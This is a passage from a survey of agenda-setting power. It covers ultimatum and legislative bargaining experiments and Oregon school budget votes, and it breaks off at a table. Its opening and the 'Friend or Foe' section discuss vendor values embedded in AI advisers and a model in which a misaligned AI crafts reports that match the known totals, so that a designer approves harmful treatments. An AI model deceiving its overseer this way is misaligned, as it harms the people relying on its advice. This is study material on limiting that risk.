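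The user of a commercial AI system may neither see a change in its aims nor have any say in it. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an organisation that buys such a system for decision support also takes on its vendor's value judgements, and that a system which proposes the options can gain real authority even if managers sign off. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards chosen values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The training changed which stakeholders the model favoured but didn't make it neutral between them. It also made the model less likely to change a recommendation when the circumstances called for it.

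A proposer may also value drafting the proposal, apart from the outcome. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models agents who get a private benefit from making decisions.

### Paying a committee for what it knows

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argue in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* that a legislature can benefit from a closed rule, under which it agrees not to amend a committee's bill, because it gains information in return. This holds only if the committee's aims are close to the legislature's.

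In their model, the outcome of a policy is the policy plus an unknown amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For example, farm income depends on the subsidy Congress sets and on what farmers earn elsewhere. The legislature first chooses an open or a closed rule. The committee then decides whether to spend resources to learn the unknown amount, and proposes a bill. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal outcome.

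Under the open rule, the legislature can rewrite the bill to suit itself. A farm committee that wants farm income to be higher than the legislature wants therefore has a reason to understate what farmers earn elsewhere. The legislature knows this and discounts what the committee reports, so the committee can credibly communicate only a rough range for those earnings.

Under the closed rule, if the fall-back would turn out badly enough, the committee can propose a bill that delivers its own ideal outcome, and the legislature accepts. The legislature gives up a small distance in policy and gets rid of most of the uncertainty. These are its average losses according to the model's formulas, if the fall-back is the policy it would choose without any research:

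| Distance between the two ideals | No research | Research, open rule | Research, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.041 |

At a distance of 0.05, the loss under the closed rule is about one-fifth of the loss under the open rule. At 0.15 the two losses are almost equal, and beyond about 0.16 the legislature does better with the open rule if the committee would do the research either way.

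The closed rule also gives the committee more reason to do the research. At a distance of 0.05, the committee would accept up to 0.067 of research effort under the open rule and 0.085 under the closed rule, measured in the same units as the losses. If the effort required falls between those figures, the committee does the research only under the closed rule. When the committee is very distant, the legislature prefers the open rule however much effort the research takes.

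The argument holds only if the legislature keeps its promise to restrict amendments. Once a bill has revealed what the committee knows, a majority would like to amend it, and US House members vote on the rule for a bill after the committee has reported it. Gilligan and Krehbiel reply that precedents and the House Rules Committee make such promises fairly reliable. They also point to a special energy committee that the House set up in the 1970s after several sessions had failed to pass energy legislation. The legislation passed after the House gave the committee extra staff, chose more moderate members than those of many committees that had shared the subject, and allowed only the committee's own amendments on the floor.

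House voting records fit one of the model's implications. *Testing an informational theory of legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) found that bills were less likely to get a closed rule when their sponsors' preferences were more biased. But if the committee has to get its information from a lobbyist, the legislature may do better to appoint a biased committee than one that shares its preferences, according to a model in *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013).

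### An adviser that is either friend or foe

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the legislature knows how far the committee's aims are from its own. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much to rely on an AI system when nobody knows whether it shares its user's aims.

In the model, a designer must decide which patients get a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones. The AI knows how need relates to patients' other attributes, such as diet or recent travel. The designer chooses which attributes to show the AI, asks how they relate to need, and then treats every group in which, according to the AI's report, at least half the patients need treatment.

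An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI wants the designer to do as badly as possible, but the designer already knows the overall share and would catch a report that didn't match it.

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer shows the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have. In both the best and worst cases, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment. At best, the AI reports this. At worst, it reports that none of them need treatment and that two-thirds of the other patients do. This report matches the known total, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%, and the designer then treats the 60% of patients who don't need treatment.

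An attribute shared by slightly under 20% of patients is safer. The AI can still mislead the designer about that group, but it can't get the rest treated, because even if the rest included everyone who needs treatment, slightly fewer than half of them would need it.

| Share of patients the attribute picks out | Best average payoff | Worst average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
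| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Suppose the designer expects the best case from an aligned AI and the worst case from a misaligned one. The designer should then use the 40% attribute if the chance of misalignment is below one-third, use the 20% attribute if it is between one-third and one-half, and show the AI nothing if it is above one-half. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the middle option is no longer worth choosing, because each extra unit of possible gain brings exactly one unit of possible loss. The designer then trusts the AI fully if the chance of misalignment is below one-half and ignores it if the chance is higher.

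The designer can tolerate more risk if they can limit how much an attribute could reveal. Fudenberg and Liang find that, for intermediate levels of risk, the best attributes can prove that a patient needs treatment but never that one doesn't. Some patients outside the group the attribute picks out will then need treatment too, which limits the harm a false report can do. If 30% of patients need treatment, a designer who can find such attributes should keep using the AI until the chance of misalignment reaches about 71%.

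The designer has the final say over every treatment, yet the result can be much worse than the fall-back of treating nobody. Unlike the veto holder in the setter model, who can see where a proposal lies, the designer can't check the AI's report beyond the overall totals, and may approve a harmful plan because it looks like a good one. A limit on how many patients the report can affect, set before the AI gives any advice, protects the designer.

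The model covers a single decision, and its best and worst cases assume that the attributes turn out to be as helpful or as dangerous as possible. It includes only two kinds of AI, one that wants exactly what the designer wants and one that wants the opposite. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work, so their result doesn't settle how much to show an AI whose aims are close but not identical to the designer's.

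## Ultimatum game experiments

Experimenters have tested the simplest model, the one-round split of 100 units, far more directly than field researchers can test the other models. In theory, the veto holder gets at most 1 unit. In experiments, proposers usually offer around 40, and veto holders often refuse offers below about 20.

### The first experiment

Werner Güth, an economist at the University of Cologne, received 1,000 marks for experiments at a workshop in 1977. Earlier studies had found that people often divide rewards evenly, and he wondered whether they would still do so if the other side could respond. Subjects in bargaining experiments usually talked face to face, and Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that he wanted to limit the influence of attraction, trust and earlier acquaintance.

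*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports an experiment in which 21 pairs of players divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. The average offer was 37%, and seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half, according to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. One veto holder turned down an offer of 1.20 marks out of 4.

The subjects played again a week later. This time the average offer was 32%, only two proposers offered half, and veto holders refused about a quarter of the offers. Asking for more probably earned proposers less. In the first week, they asked for 63% on average and were rarely refused. In the second, they asked for 68% but lost about a quarter of the deals, which works out to roughly 51% on average.

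In 1985, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tried to defend backward induction by adding a second round, in which a responder who had refused the first offer could propose how to split a quarter of the original sum. The responder could keep nearly all of that quarter, so backward induction predicts a first offer of about 25%. They concluded that the theory predicted behaviour reasonably well after players had a little practice, except in the one-round game.

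Later results fit the theory less well. Güth and Reinhard Tietz made the sum available in the second round either a tenth or nine-tenths of the sum in the first. In both cases, the theory predicts that one side gets only a tenth of the original money, but no pair ever agreed on such a split. Another team recorded which figures people looked at on a screen. People made their first offers before checking how much money the later rounds would contain, so they can't have been reasoning backwards from those rounds.

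### What people usually offer

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4% of the sum being divided, and veto holders refused 16.2% of offers. Proposers who had played before offered less than beginners.

These averages imply that, out of 100 units, a proposer gets about 50 and a veto holder about 34, while the other 16 are lost to refusals. The proposer's advantage is therefore only about 16 units, compared with 98 in theory. The real gap is probably a little smaller, since veto holders mostly refuse the low offers.

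Most of the subjects were students, often of economics or business, and half of the experiments used sums of $10 or less. More than a third of the results came from the United States. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, where 21 proposers offered an average of 26% of the sum. Henrich (2000) argued that if others could replicate such results, economists would have to reconsider the assumption that all humans make economic decisions in the same way.

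He and his colleagues later ran the game in 15 societies and again found large differences. In Papua New Guinea, veto holders commonly refused offers of more than half. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* suggests that they disliked inequality even in their own favour, or didn't want to be indebted for a large gift. But no society has matched the theory, which predicts offers close to zero that everyone accepts.

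The causes of the differences are harder to identify. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that veto holders' behavior varied by region while proposers' did not, and standard measures of national culture explained almost none of this variation. They also point out that most comparisons use one city per country. One such study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse.

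### Fairness or fear of refusal

A proposer who offers 40 out of 100 may want to be fair, or may expect the veto holder to refuse a smaller offer. The ultimatum game alone can't separate these motives. According to Güth and Kocher, veto holders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, but the acceptance rate falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. A proposer who offers 40 therefore almost certainly keeps 60. Offering 20 would earn him more on average only if veto holders accepted more than three-quarters of the time, and they usually accept less often than that. A selfish proposer who understood this would offer about as much as a fair-minded one.

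In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse the offer, so any gift must have some motive other than fear of refusal. In an earlier meta-analysis cited in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), dictators gave away 28.3% on average, and 36% gave nothing.

Combining these figures with the averages for the ultimatum game gives a rough comparison, out of 100 units:

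| | First player takes home | Second player takes home | Lost through refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, theory | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Dictator game, experiments | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| Ultimatum game, theory | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Ultimatum game, experiments | 50 | 34 | 16 |

The veto raises the average offer by about 12 units, from 28 to 40. The responder loses some of that gain when she refuses offers, so she earns only about 6 units more than someone who cannot refuse. The veto costs the proposer about 22 units. It is also worth more to the responder than the extra money, because a person who refuses 10 units shows that she would rather have nothing than accept that split.

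The two averages come from different experiments with different subjects, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) made a cleaner comparison by running both games. When the researchers paid the players, the results of the two games differed significantly, so fairness alone can't explain ultimatum offers. When they didn't pay, they could not replicate their ultimatum results.

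People are also generous partly because the money is a windfall. Dictators give less when they have earned it. Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles in the ultimatum game, and people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Hardly any of these proposers offered an equal split, and offers were around a third of the total. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues made whoever scored better on a quiz the proposer, which also made equal splits less common. Real agenda setters are often elected, appointed or chosen by seniority, so they may feel similarly entitled to a larger share.

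Economists have tried to account for the refusals by changing what the veto holder wants. In a well-known model from 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assume that people dislike having less than others. Suppose the proposer offers her s units out of 100 and keeps 100 − s. If s is at most 50, the offer is worth

s − a(100 − 2s)

to her, where a measures how much she minds being behind. She refuses if this is negative, which happens when s is below 100a/(1 + 2a). If a is 0.5, she refuses anything under 25.

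Backward induction then works much as before. A selfish proposer who knows that a is 0.5 offers 25 and keeps 75. The responder accepts, but by her own standards she is no better off than if she had refused. An offer of 25 is therefore consistent with the proposer taking the whole gain, if that gain includes the responder's feelings about the split as well as her money. But the model can't explain why some people in Papua New Guinea refused more than half, because it never predicts such refusals.

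### When refusing is expensive

If Fehr and Schmidt's formula were exactly right, the size of the sum would not affect which shares people refuse. Someone who refuses 20 out of 100 would also refuse 20,000 out of 100,000, because her resentment would grow in proportion to the sum.

In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of the size of the sum in villages in north-east India, using sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). The largest sum was roughly a year's income. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers, because they might otherwise have seen too few to learn how people respond to them. Veto holders were less likely to refuse an offer of a given percentage when the sum was large.

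Proposers also offered smaller shares as the sum rose, although the amounts in rupees increased. At the highest stake, a large part of a year's income, only one of 24 veto holders refused. At the next-highest stake, about a month's income, they rejected more than a quarter of the proposals, according to the blog summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). People will evidently give up a good deal of money to reject a split they resent.

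Lisa Cameron ran the ultimatum game in Indonesia with sums of up to three times a participant's average monthly spending (*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, 1999). Veto holders again became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers hardly changed their offers. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies of ultimatum and dictator games, with 3,233 participants, and found that raising the stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations). The effect on dictators' gifts was small (0.14 standard deviations) but statistically significant.

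Proposers don't take more advantage of veto holders who have become easier to please, possibly because a refusal also costs the proposer more. A proposer who would risk losing $6 to gain another $2 may not risk $600 to gain another $200. Most of these studies also raised the stakes much less than the Indian one did. Some of the best-known compared $5 with $10, or $10 with $100.

### Hidden sums and hidden offers

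A veto holder can't resent an unequal split if she doesn't know it is unequal. Güth and colleagues tested this in 1996 with a game in which only the proposer knew whether the sum was large or small. Most proposers with the large sum offered what would have been a fair share of the small one, and veto holders never refused these offers. If the sum might be $15 or $30, for example, a proposer with $30 can offer $7.50, which looks like an even split of $15, and keep $22.50.

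A veto holder can gain from knowing how much there is to divide and what people in her position usually get. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's *Social Comparisons in Ultimatum Bargaining* (2004) reports games in which the sum could be either $15 or $30. Telling veto holders what other proposers had offered on average raised offers and made veto holders more likely to refuse an offer of a given size. When the sum was $30, telling veto holders so had about as large an effect on offers and refusals.

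Güth and Kirchkamp (2012), in *Will you accept without knowing what?*, studied the Yes-No game, in which the veto holder must accept or refuse the proposer's offer before she learns what it is. They compare this to taking a job when the contract states the salary but not the hours. She can still leave both players with nothing by refusing, but she can't refuse only the low offers.

Newspaper readers, business executives and students played for 100 or 1,000 euros in a version of the game where responders had to accept or refuse an offer without seeing it. Responders refused 6.6% of the time when the sum was 100 euros and 4.5% when it was 1,000. Students in the laboratory refused least often, at 0.8%. A responder who cannot see the offer has to rely on the proposer's goodwill, because a greedy offer is no more likely to be refused than a generous one.

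Proposers in this game still offered 37.6% of the smaller sum and 36.4% of the larger, nearly as much as in ordinary ultimatum games. This counts against fear as the main reason for generous offers. But Güth and Kirchkamp paid only 40 randomly chosen participants, so generosity cost most people nothing, which weakens this evidence. Low offers were more common in an earlier laboratory version with 20 euros to divide, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

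### One proposer or nine

In a study published in 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues compared the two-person ultimatum game with an auction-like market in which nine proposers made offers to one veto holder. They ran both in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. In the two-person game, many offers were at or near an equal split. Average offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel.

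With nine proposers, the differences between cities disappeared, and the veto holder got almost everything. Roth and colleagues inferred that differences in language, currency or experimenters had not caused the variation in the two-person game, since they would have affected the nine-proposer game too.

People from the same four cities therefore looked fair-minded in the game with one proposer and competitive in the game with nine, though their motives may have been the same in both. A single proposer who wants an equal split can offer one and will probably get it. If one of nine proposers offers half, somebody else offers more and he gets nothing. Even if he wants an equal result, he can't bring it about, so he may as well bid against the others.

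A veto holder facing one proposer gets much of her share because she can see the offer, knows how much there is to divide, and is willing to lose the money by refusing. With nine proposers, she only has to take the highest bid. She doesn't need to know the size of the sum, because the bidding reveals it, and she never has to refuse a deal that would leave her better off.

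## Laboratory committees with proposers and vetoes

Competition helped the veto holder when there were nine proposers, but under majority voting it helps the proposer, because voters compete for a place in one proposer's coalition. In experiments, proposers usually get more than anyone else, but much less than the theory predicts.

### A monopoly setter and a committee

The economist William Niskanen argued that a government bureau with a monopoly on proposals can dictate to a legislature, much as the setter does in the Romer–Rosenthal model. Eavey and Miller (1984) tested this in the laboratory in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* and found that a monopoly allowed the setter to bargain with the voters but not to impose his favourite option on them.

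Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, let agenda setters compete in three-person committee games. Duplicating the bureau was not enough to produce competition. This fits the model in which rival proposers with the same aims have little reason to undercut each other.

### Dividing $25 among five people

Experiments on dividing money make the proposer's advantage easier to measure. Frechette and colleagues had groups of five students divide $25 by majority vote, and the sum shrank by a fifth after each failed round. Four groups used the closed rule and four used the open rule. Most groups played 15 games, and members got new identity numbers for each one so that nobody could reward or punish them for earlier games.

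Under the closed rule, the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts that the proposer keeps $17, gives $4 to each of two partners and nothing to the other two members. In the proposals that passed, proposers kept an average of $8.30, which left an average of about $4.20 for each of the other members. The gap was therefore about $4, compared with the predicted $15.

Proposers did learn to leave people out. In the first two games, 11% of closed-rule proposals gave two members almost nothing, and in the last two, 73% did. But proposers gave much of what they saved to the members they included.

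Members refused every first-round share below $4, accepted about 70% of those between $4 and $4.99, and accepted nearly all shares of $5 or more. An equal split would have given each person $5, and members who got that much usually voted for a proposal even if it left two colleagues with nothing, so they cared mainly about their own share.

Under the open rule, members even accepted less than the model predicts. It predicts that a member will hold out for $6, but in the first round members accepted $5 every time. They seem to have treated a fifth of the money as a fair minimum under both rules.

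The open rule still cost proposers money. They kept $6.21 on average instead of the predicted $13, and about three-quarters of first proposals passed instead of the predicted half. Most proposers included at least three colleagues, which made an amendment less likely. This was sensible given how much they were willing to ask for. Frechette and colleagues estimate that near-equal splits earned the proposer $6.14 on average, while leaving two people out would have earned $5.03.

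Closed-rule proposers, by contrast, could have earned more by asking for $15 and offering $5 to each of two partners, but almost none of them tried this. Given how members voted, that proposal would have earned the proposer about $13.38 on average, after allowing for refusals.

To see whether practice would change this, the researchers ran longer closed-rule sessions of 25 games and planted a graduate student who followed a computer program. The program took the largest share any proposer had obtained so far and added $2 to set the student's demand. By the last three games, proposers asked for $12.05 on average. The student's proposal of $15, $5 and $5 passed all three times it came to a vote. When the student offered partners only $4 or $4.50, they all refused. More practice might therefore bring proposers close to $15, but probably not to $17.

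### Smaller committees and costlier delay

In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) had groups of three students divide $30 under the closed rule. In most games the sum stayed at $30 after a refusal, so the proposer's advantage could come only from a partner's fear that the next proposer would leave her out. In other games, each refusal halved the sum.

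These are the proposers' average shares in both sets of experiments, counting only proposals that passed:

| Committee | Equal share | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, closed rule, sum shrinks by 20% | 20% | 68% | 33% |
| Five members, open rule, sum shrinks by 20% | 20% | 52% | 25% |
| Three members, closed rule, sum doesn't shrink | 33% | 67% | 49–55% |
| Three members, closed rule, sum shrinks by 50% | 33% | 83% | 50–59% |

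When the sum didn't shrink, voters refused nearly every offer below a third and many between a third and a half. A proposer who knew this would have asked for 50% to 55%, which is about what proposers got. These refusals can therefore explain nearly all of the shortfall here, whereas in the five-member closed-rule games the proposers' own caution also mattered.

When each refusal halved the sum, members should have accepted a sixth of it. They became more willing to accept offers between a third and a half, but still refused most offers below a third. Proposers took time to notice the change, and the 59% in the table comes from people who had played in an earlier session.

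Votes depend on members' continuation values as well as on whether they are offered an equal share. Guillaume Fréchette and Emanuel Vespa varied players' patience to produce a wide range of continuation values. According to Agranov's survey, *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), about 90% of votes fitted the model's rule that a member accepts any share at least as large as her continuation value. That rule explained the votes better than alternatives that ignored continuation values.

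The experiments with three members also compared the right to propose with the number of votes a person controls. In some games, two members had 45 votes each and the third had 9. Any two members made a majority, so in the Baron–Ferejohn model the third is as powerful as the others. Gamson's law, a rival theory, predicts that coalition partners divide the gains in proportion to their votes. It fits data on coalition governments, where parties receive ministries roughly in proportion to their seats.

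When the lottery gave everyone the same chance of proposing, experienced players with 9 votes asked for 52% of the money and those with 45 votes asked for 53%. Yet when Frechette, Kagel and Morelli used the kind of regression common in studies of governments, having more votes seemed to bring a larger share, even for simulated players who followed the Baron–Ferejohn model exactly. The regressions used games in which players with more votes were also more likely to propose, so the estimated effect of votes included what players gained by proposing. Studies of real governments may have the same flaw, since large parties usually get to form the coalition.

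### Results from many experiments

*The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) analysed the data from all majority-rule Baron–Ferejohn experiments through 2018. The most common winning coalition was the smallest that could pass a proposal, proposers asked for more than they offered others, and most groups agreed without delay. Results moved closer to the model's predictions as players gained experience.

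But after a proposal failed, members retaliated against its proposer and supporters. The predicted shares assume a stationary equilibrium, which rules out retaliation. A proposer who expects retaliation has good reason to ask for less. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli had looked for retaliation in their own data and found no clear sign of it, perhaps because they had fewer failed proposals to examine.

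In an experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, a committee voted on a known series of proposals, and the chair set the agenda by choosing their order. Chairs arranged the order to suit themselves, but the other members punished them only weakly. Chairs also returned favours more often than other members did, which made it worthwhile to stay on good terms with them.

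Proposers may also have an advantage in demand bargaining, where theory predicts no benefit from going first. In this procedure, members take turns stating how much they want until a majority's demands fit within the budget. In five-member committees with equal votes, the first mover still got more than the other coalition members, though the advantage was smaller than in the Baron–Ferejohn games. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, conclude that people respond less to changes in the bargaining rules than the theory predicts.

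### How talk changes the result

Members of real committees talk before they vote. *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014) added a chat stage to the closed-rule game with five members. The members divided 250 tokens worth $5, and the sum again shrank by a fifth after a refusal. After the lottery picked a proposer, members could send any message to anyone, publicly or privately, until the proposer submitted a proposal.

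According to the theory, the proposer should keep 170 tokens and pay 40 to each of two partners with or without chat. A member might promise to accept 30, but she would have no reason to keep her word, since refusing would be worth 40 to her.

Proposers took significantly more when members could chat, and their shares came very close to the prediction. Without chat, a proposer has to guess what each member will accept and may offer too much to be safe. With chat, members told him privately. They also knew he needed only two of them, so they competed for a place in the coalition by asking for less. A member who might have refused 45 tokens without chat had a reason to offer her vote for 45 when a colleague might do the same.

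Baranski and Kagel (2015) found the same effect in committees of three. Members told the proposer how much they would accept to be included and argued that the third member should get nothing. They usually accepted that amount when it was offered, but those who asked for the least were more likely to break their promises, and proposers often avoided them.

Talk has the opposite effect when every member has a veto. In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) repeated the experiment but required all five members to agree. The predicted shares are 90 tokens for the proposer and 40 for each of the others.

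| Unanimity rule | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that failed to agree at once | 44% | Under 7% |
| Share of the money lost through delay | About 15% | About 1% |
| Typical agreement | Proposer gets the most (over 85% of agreements) | Exact equal split (over 90% of agreements) |

The proposer needed every vote, so members couldn't undercut each other by offering to accept less. They mostly wrote to the whole group rather than privately, and these public messages tended to call for equal treatment. Every member also had a chance to propose if the first proposal failed, so the result doesn't show how well people with only a veto would do.

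### One member with a veto

In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) studied committees of three in which one member had a veto and could also propose. A failed vote cost some groups 50% of the money and others 5%.

In Winter's model, if all three members are equally likely to propose, the veto member gets on average about 43% of the money when delay costs 50% of it, and 84% when delay costs 5%. In the 5% case, a proposer without a veto should offer her about 80% and keep only 20%.

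In the experiment, committees with a veto member took longer to agree, especially when delay cost little. Agranov's survey attributes most of the difference to members without a veto, who often failed to pass their first proposals. Veto members who proposed got significantly more than other proposers, including those in committees without a veto, but less than predicted. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto members.

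These results reflect both the value of a veto and the value of proposing. Kagel and colleagues added a treatment to separate the two, and according to the survey, veto power mattered more than proposal power.

Nunnari ran an experiment with 96 students in San Diego to test his model of repeated bargaining, in which each agreement becomes the fallback for the next round. Committees of three divided 60 units, worth $2, in every round. Each member, including the one with a veto, had a one-in-three chance of proposing, and a proposal needed the veto member's vote and one other to pass. After each round, a die roll decided whether the game would continue, with a 50% chance of continuing in some sessions and 75% in others.

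The model predicts that the veto member's share rises over time until she has nearly everything. She can block any cut to her share, and to increase it she needs the support of only one of the other two members, whom she can pay with money taken from the third.

Her average share rose from round to round, and it rose faster in the sessions with shorter expected games. Once she had at least two-thirds of the money, she kept at least that much in the next round 97% to 98% of the time. But divisions that gave everyone a substantial share lasted much longer than the model predicts. They should break down at once, yet 80% of them survived to the next round in the sessions with longer expected games.

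Nunnari also proves that a veto member who never gets to propose keeps exactly her initial share, under some conditions on how players behave. He didn't test this case in the laboratory. But when other members proposed in his experiment, the proposals that passed raised the veto member's share by an average of 4 to 7 units out of 60, although in the model they offer her no increase. A veto holder who couldn't propose might therefore gain something too, though perhaps less than the veto members in his experiment, since they could refuse a poor offer and hope to propose next.

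### Short games and lasting power

Frechette and colleagues list several reasons why results from their five-member committees may not apply to legislatures. The student players are less experienced than politicians, divide sums that are trivial compared with a public budget, and have no expert staff to advise them. Most of the experiments also did not allow players to talk to each other. Under majority rule, talk brings proposers' shares close to the predicted level, so experiments without it may understate the advantage of proposers in real committees.

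The games are also short. Researchers shuffle groups or identities between games so that each one resembles a single encounter, whereas members of a legislature may deal with each other for years. Marina Agranov, Christopher Cotton and Chloe Tergiman studied longer relationships by having groups divide money repeatedly. In one version, a proposer kept the job as long as a majority supported him. In the other, a lottery chose a new proposer each round. The stationary theory predicts the same divisions in both.

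Agranov reports that proposers who could keep the job often held it for long stretches, repeatedly rewarded the same partners, and earned much more than the other members. When a lottery chose the proposer each round, most groups divided the money equally among everyone.

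## School budget votes in Oregon and other states

School boards and voters bargain over large sums year after year, unlike students in laboratory experiments. In Oregon, they did so under rules very close to those of the Romer–Rosenthal model.

Only the board could propose a budget, and voters could only approve or reject it. A board that lost could try again, but the law allowed at most eight votes a year. If it never won, the district had to run on fall-back funding that neither side could change that year. The state constitution set the main local part of this funding by a formula tied to the district's spending in 1916. That amount could grow by only 6% a year. Governor Victor Atiyeh later proposed a replacement for this limit in a ballot petition, the State of Oregon's *Constitutionally Creates New School Tax Bases, Changes Levy Growth Limit*.

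A district that had spent little in 1916 and grown quickly since might have a fall-back too small to open its schools. In some districts, failed votes closed the schools for several months. Portland's fall-back was so high that its board usually didn't hold a vote. Because fall-backs varied so much for reasons that went back decades, researchers could look for their effect on budgets.

### The threat of closed schools

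Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Sixty-nine districts passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. First proposals averaged $957 per pupil, while the fallback averaged about $487, including $229 of state aid.

The researchers first estimated how much schooling a typical voter in each district would want, given family income, the number of pupils per family and what each extra dollar per pupil would cost a household. They then checked whether the fall-back explained any of the remaining differences in proposed spending. Boards whose fall-back was just below about $211 per pupil proposed 14% more than boards just above that level. Ladha and colleagues interpret $211 as the point below which voters expected the schools to close. Below that point, the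 exact size of the fall-back shouldn't matter, since the schools would be closed anyway.

If competition brought the median voter's favourite budget to a vote, we would not expect such a jump. But the results above the threshold fit the simple setter model less well. A fall-back 10% higher went with a proposal about 2% higher there, whereas the model predicts a lower proposal as long as the fall-back is below the median voter's ideal. At twice the threshold, proposals were back to about the level found in districts under threat of closure. Ladha and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes ambiguous if the board doesn't know who will vote. Another possibility is that districts that spent heavily in 1916 still wanted more schooling in 1971.

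The vote results fit the model better. A board that wants the largest budget it can get, and knows what voters will accept, should win narrowly. The typical first proposal got about 53% of the vote. The researchers estimate that asking for $50 per pupil too much would have cut this to about 45%.

*Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) summarises earlier studies of Oregon by Romer, Rosenthal and Radu Filimon, which had reached similar conclusions. Districts under threat of closure spent about 15% more per pupil than those whose fall-back was just enough to keep schools open. Districts that held no vote spent over 99% of the fall-back the law allowed them, whereas a board that only wanted to give the median voter her ideal budget would sometimes have spent less.

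### State aid that voters overlooked

Ladha and colleagues also found that voters acted as if state aid did not exist, and estimated that voters overlooked 97% of it. In *Asymmetric information and agenda control* (1982), Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal had developed the spending equation that allows for this.

Suppose voters would approve total spending of $730 per pupil, and the state gives the district $229 per pupil in aid. If voters count the aid, the board can ask them for only about $500 in local taxes. If they overlook it, they approve $730 in local taxes and the board spends $959. The researchers estimate that state aid raised proposed spending by about 30% in this way, with no cut in local taxes.

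Because voters overlooked the aid, the fall-back also looked worse to them than it was. Average state aid alone was more than $211, so if voters had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold.

By these estimates, voter ignorance was worth about twice as much to the boards as the threat of closure. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a board that shared voters' aims could have used the aid to reduce their taxes. Still, a board that gains from voters' ignorance has an advantage in information as well as the right to propose, and better-informed voters could have removed the information advantage without changing who writes the budget.

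Later evidence on state aid suggests the opposite. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) examines Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. Large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar. They still got more spending than the median voter wanted, by relying on low fall-back budgets and the implied threat of school closures.

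### Asking again for the same amount

According to a model that Romer and Rosenthal published in 1979, a board that can hold several votes should start high and ask for less after each defeat. Few Oregon boards did this. Of the 42 that lost the first vote in 1971, 16 resubmitted the same budget and 3 asked for slightly more. Another 13 cut their request by 2% or less, and only 10 made a larger cut. All 42 eventually passed a budget.

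Turnout may explain why boards conceded so little. Ladha and colleagues cite Daniel Rubinfeld's study of a Michigan school district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one. More people voted the second time, especially women with school-age children, who tended to support the budget. In Oregon, too, turnout was higher when a budget passed than on the first vote. In some districts the number of "no" votes fell even though many more people voted, which suggests that some opponents changed their minds as school closure became more likely.

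This is still a form of agenda power, since the board wins by putting the same choice to voters again as the fall-back gets closer. But the basic model assumes that each person's preferences and chance of voting stay fixed, and a defeat seems to change both.

### A milder fall-back in New York

New York's fallback was much milder. If voters rejected a budget, the board could adopt a "contingency" budget that paid for teachers and other ordinary expenses but might cut activities such as interscholastic sports. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts outside the cities in the 1975–76 school year. Voters rejected 142 first proposals, and 60 districts ended up with contingency budgets.

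Those 60 districts didn't spend noticeably less than the rest. The setter model can explain this if contingency budgets were close to what the median voter wanted. Suppose she wants a budget of 50. If the contingency budget is 52, she won't approve anything higher, so the board spends 52. If it is 48, she will accept up to 52, so the board again spends 52.

Results varied with the size of the district:

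| Pupils | Districts | Average "yes" vote, first try | First proposals rejected | Average "yes" vote, second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
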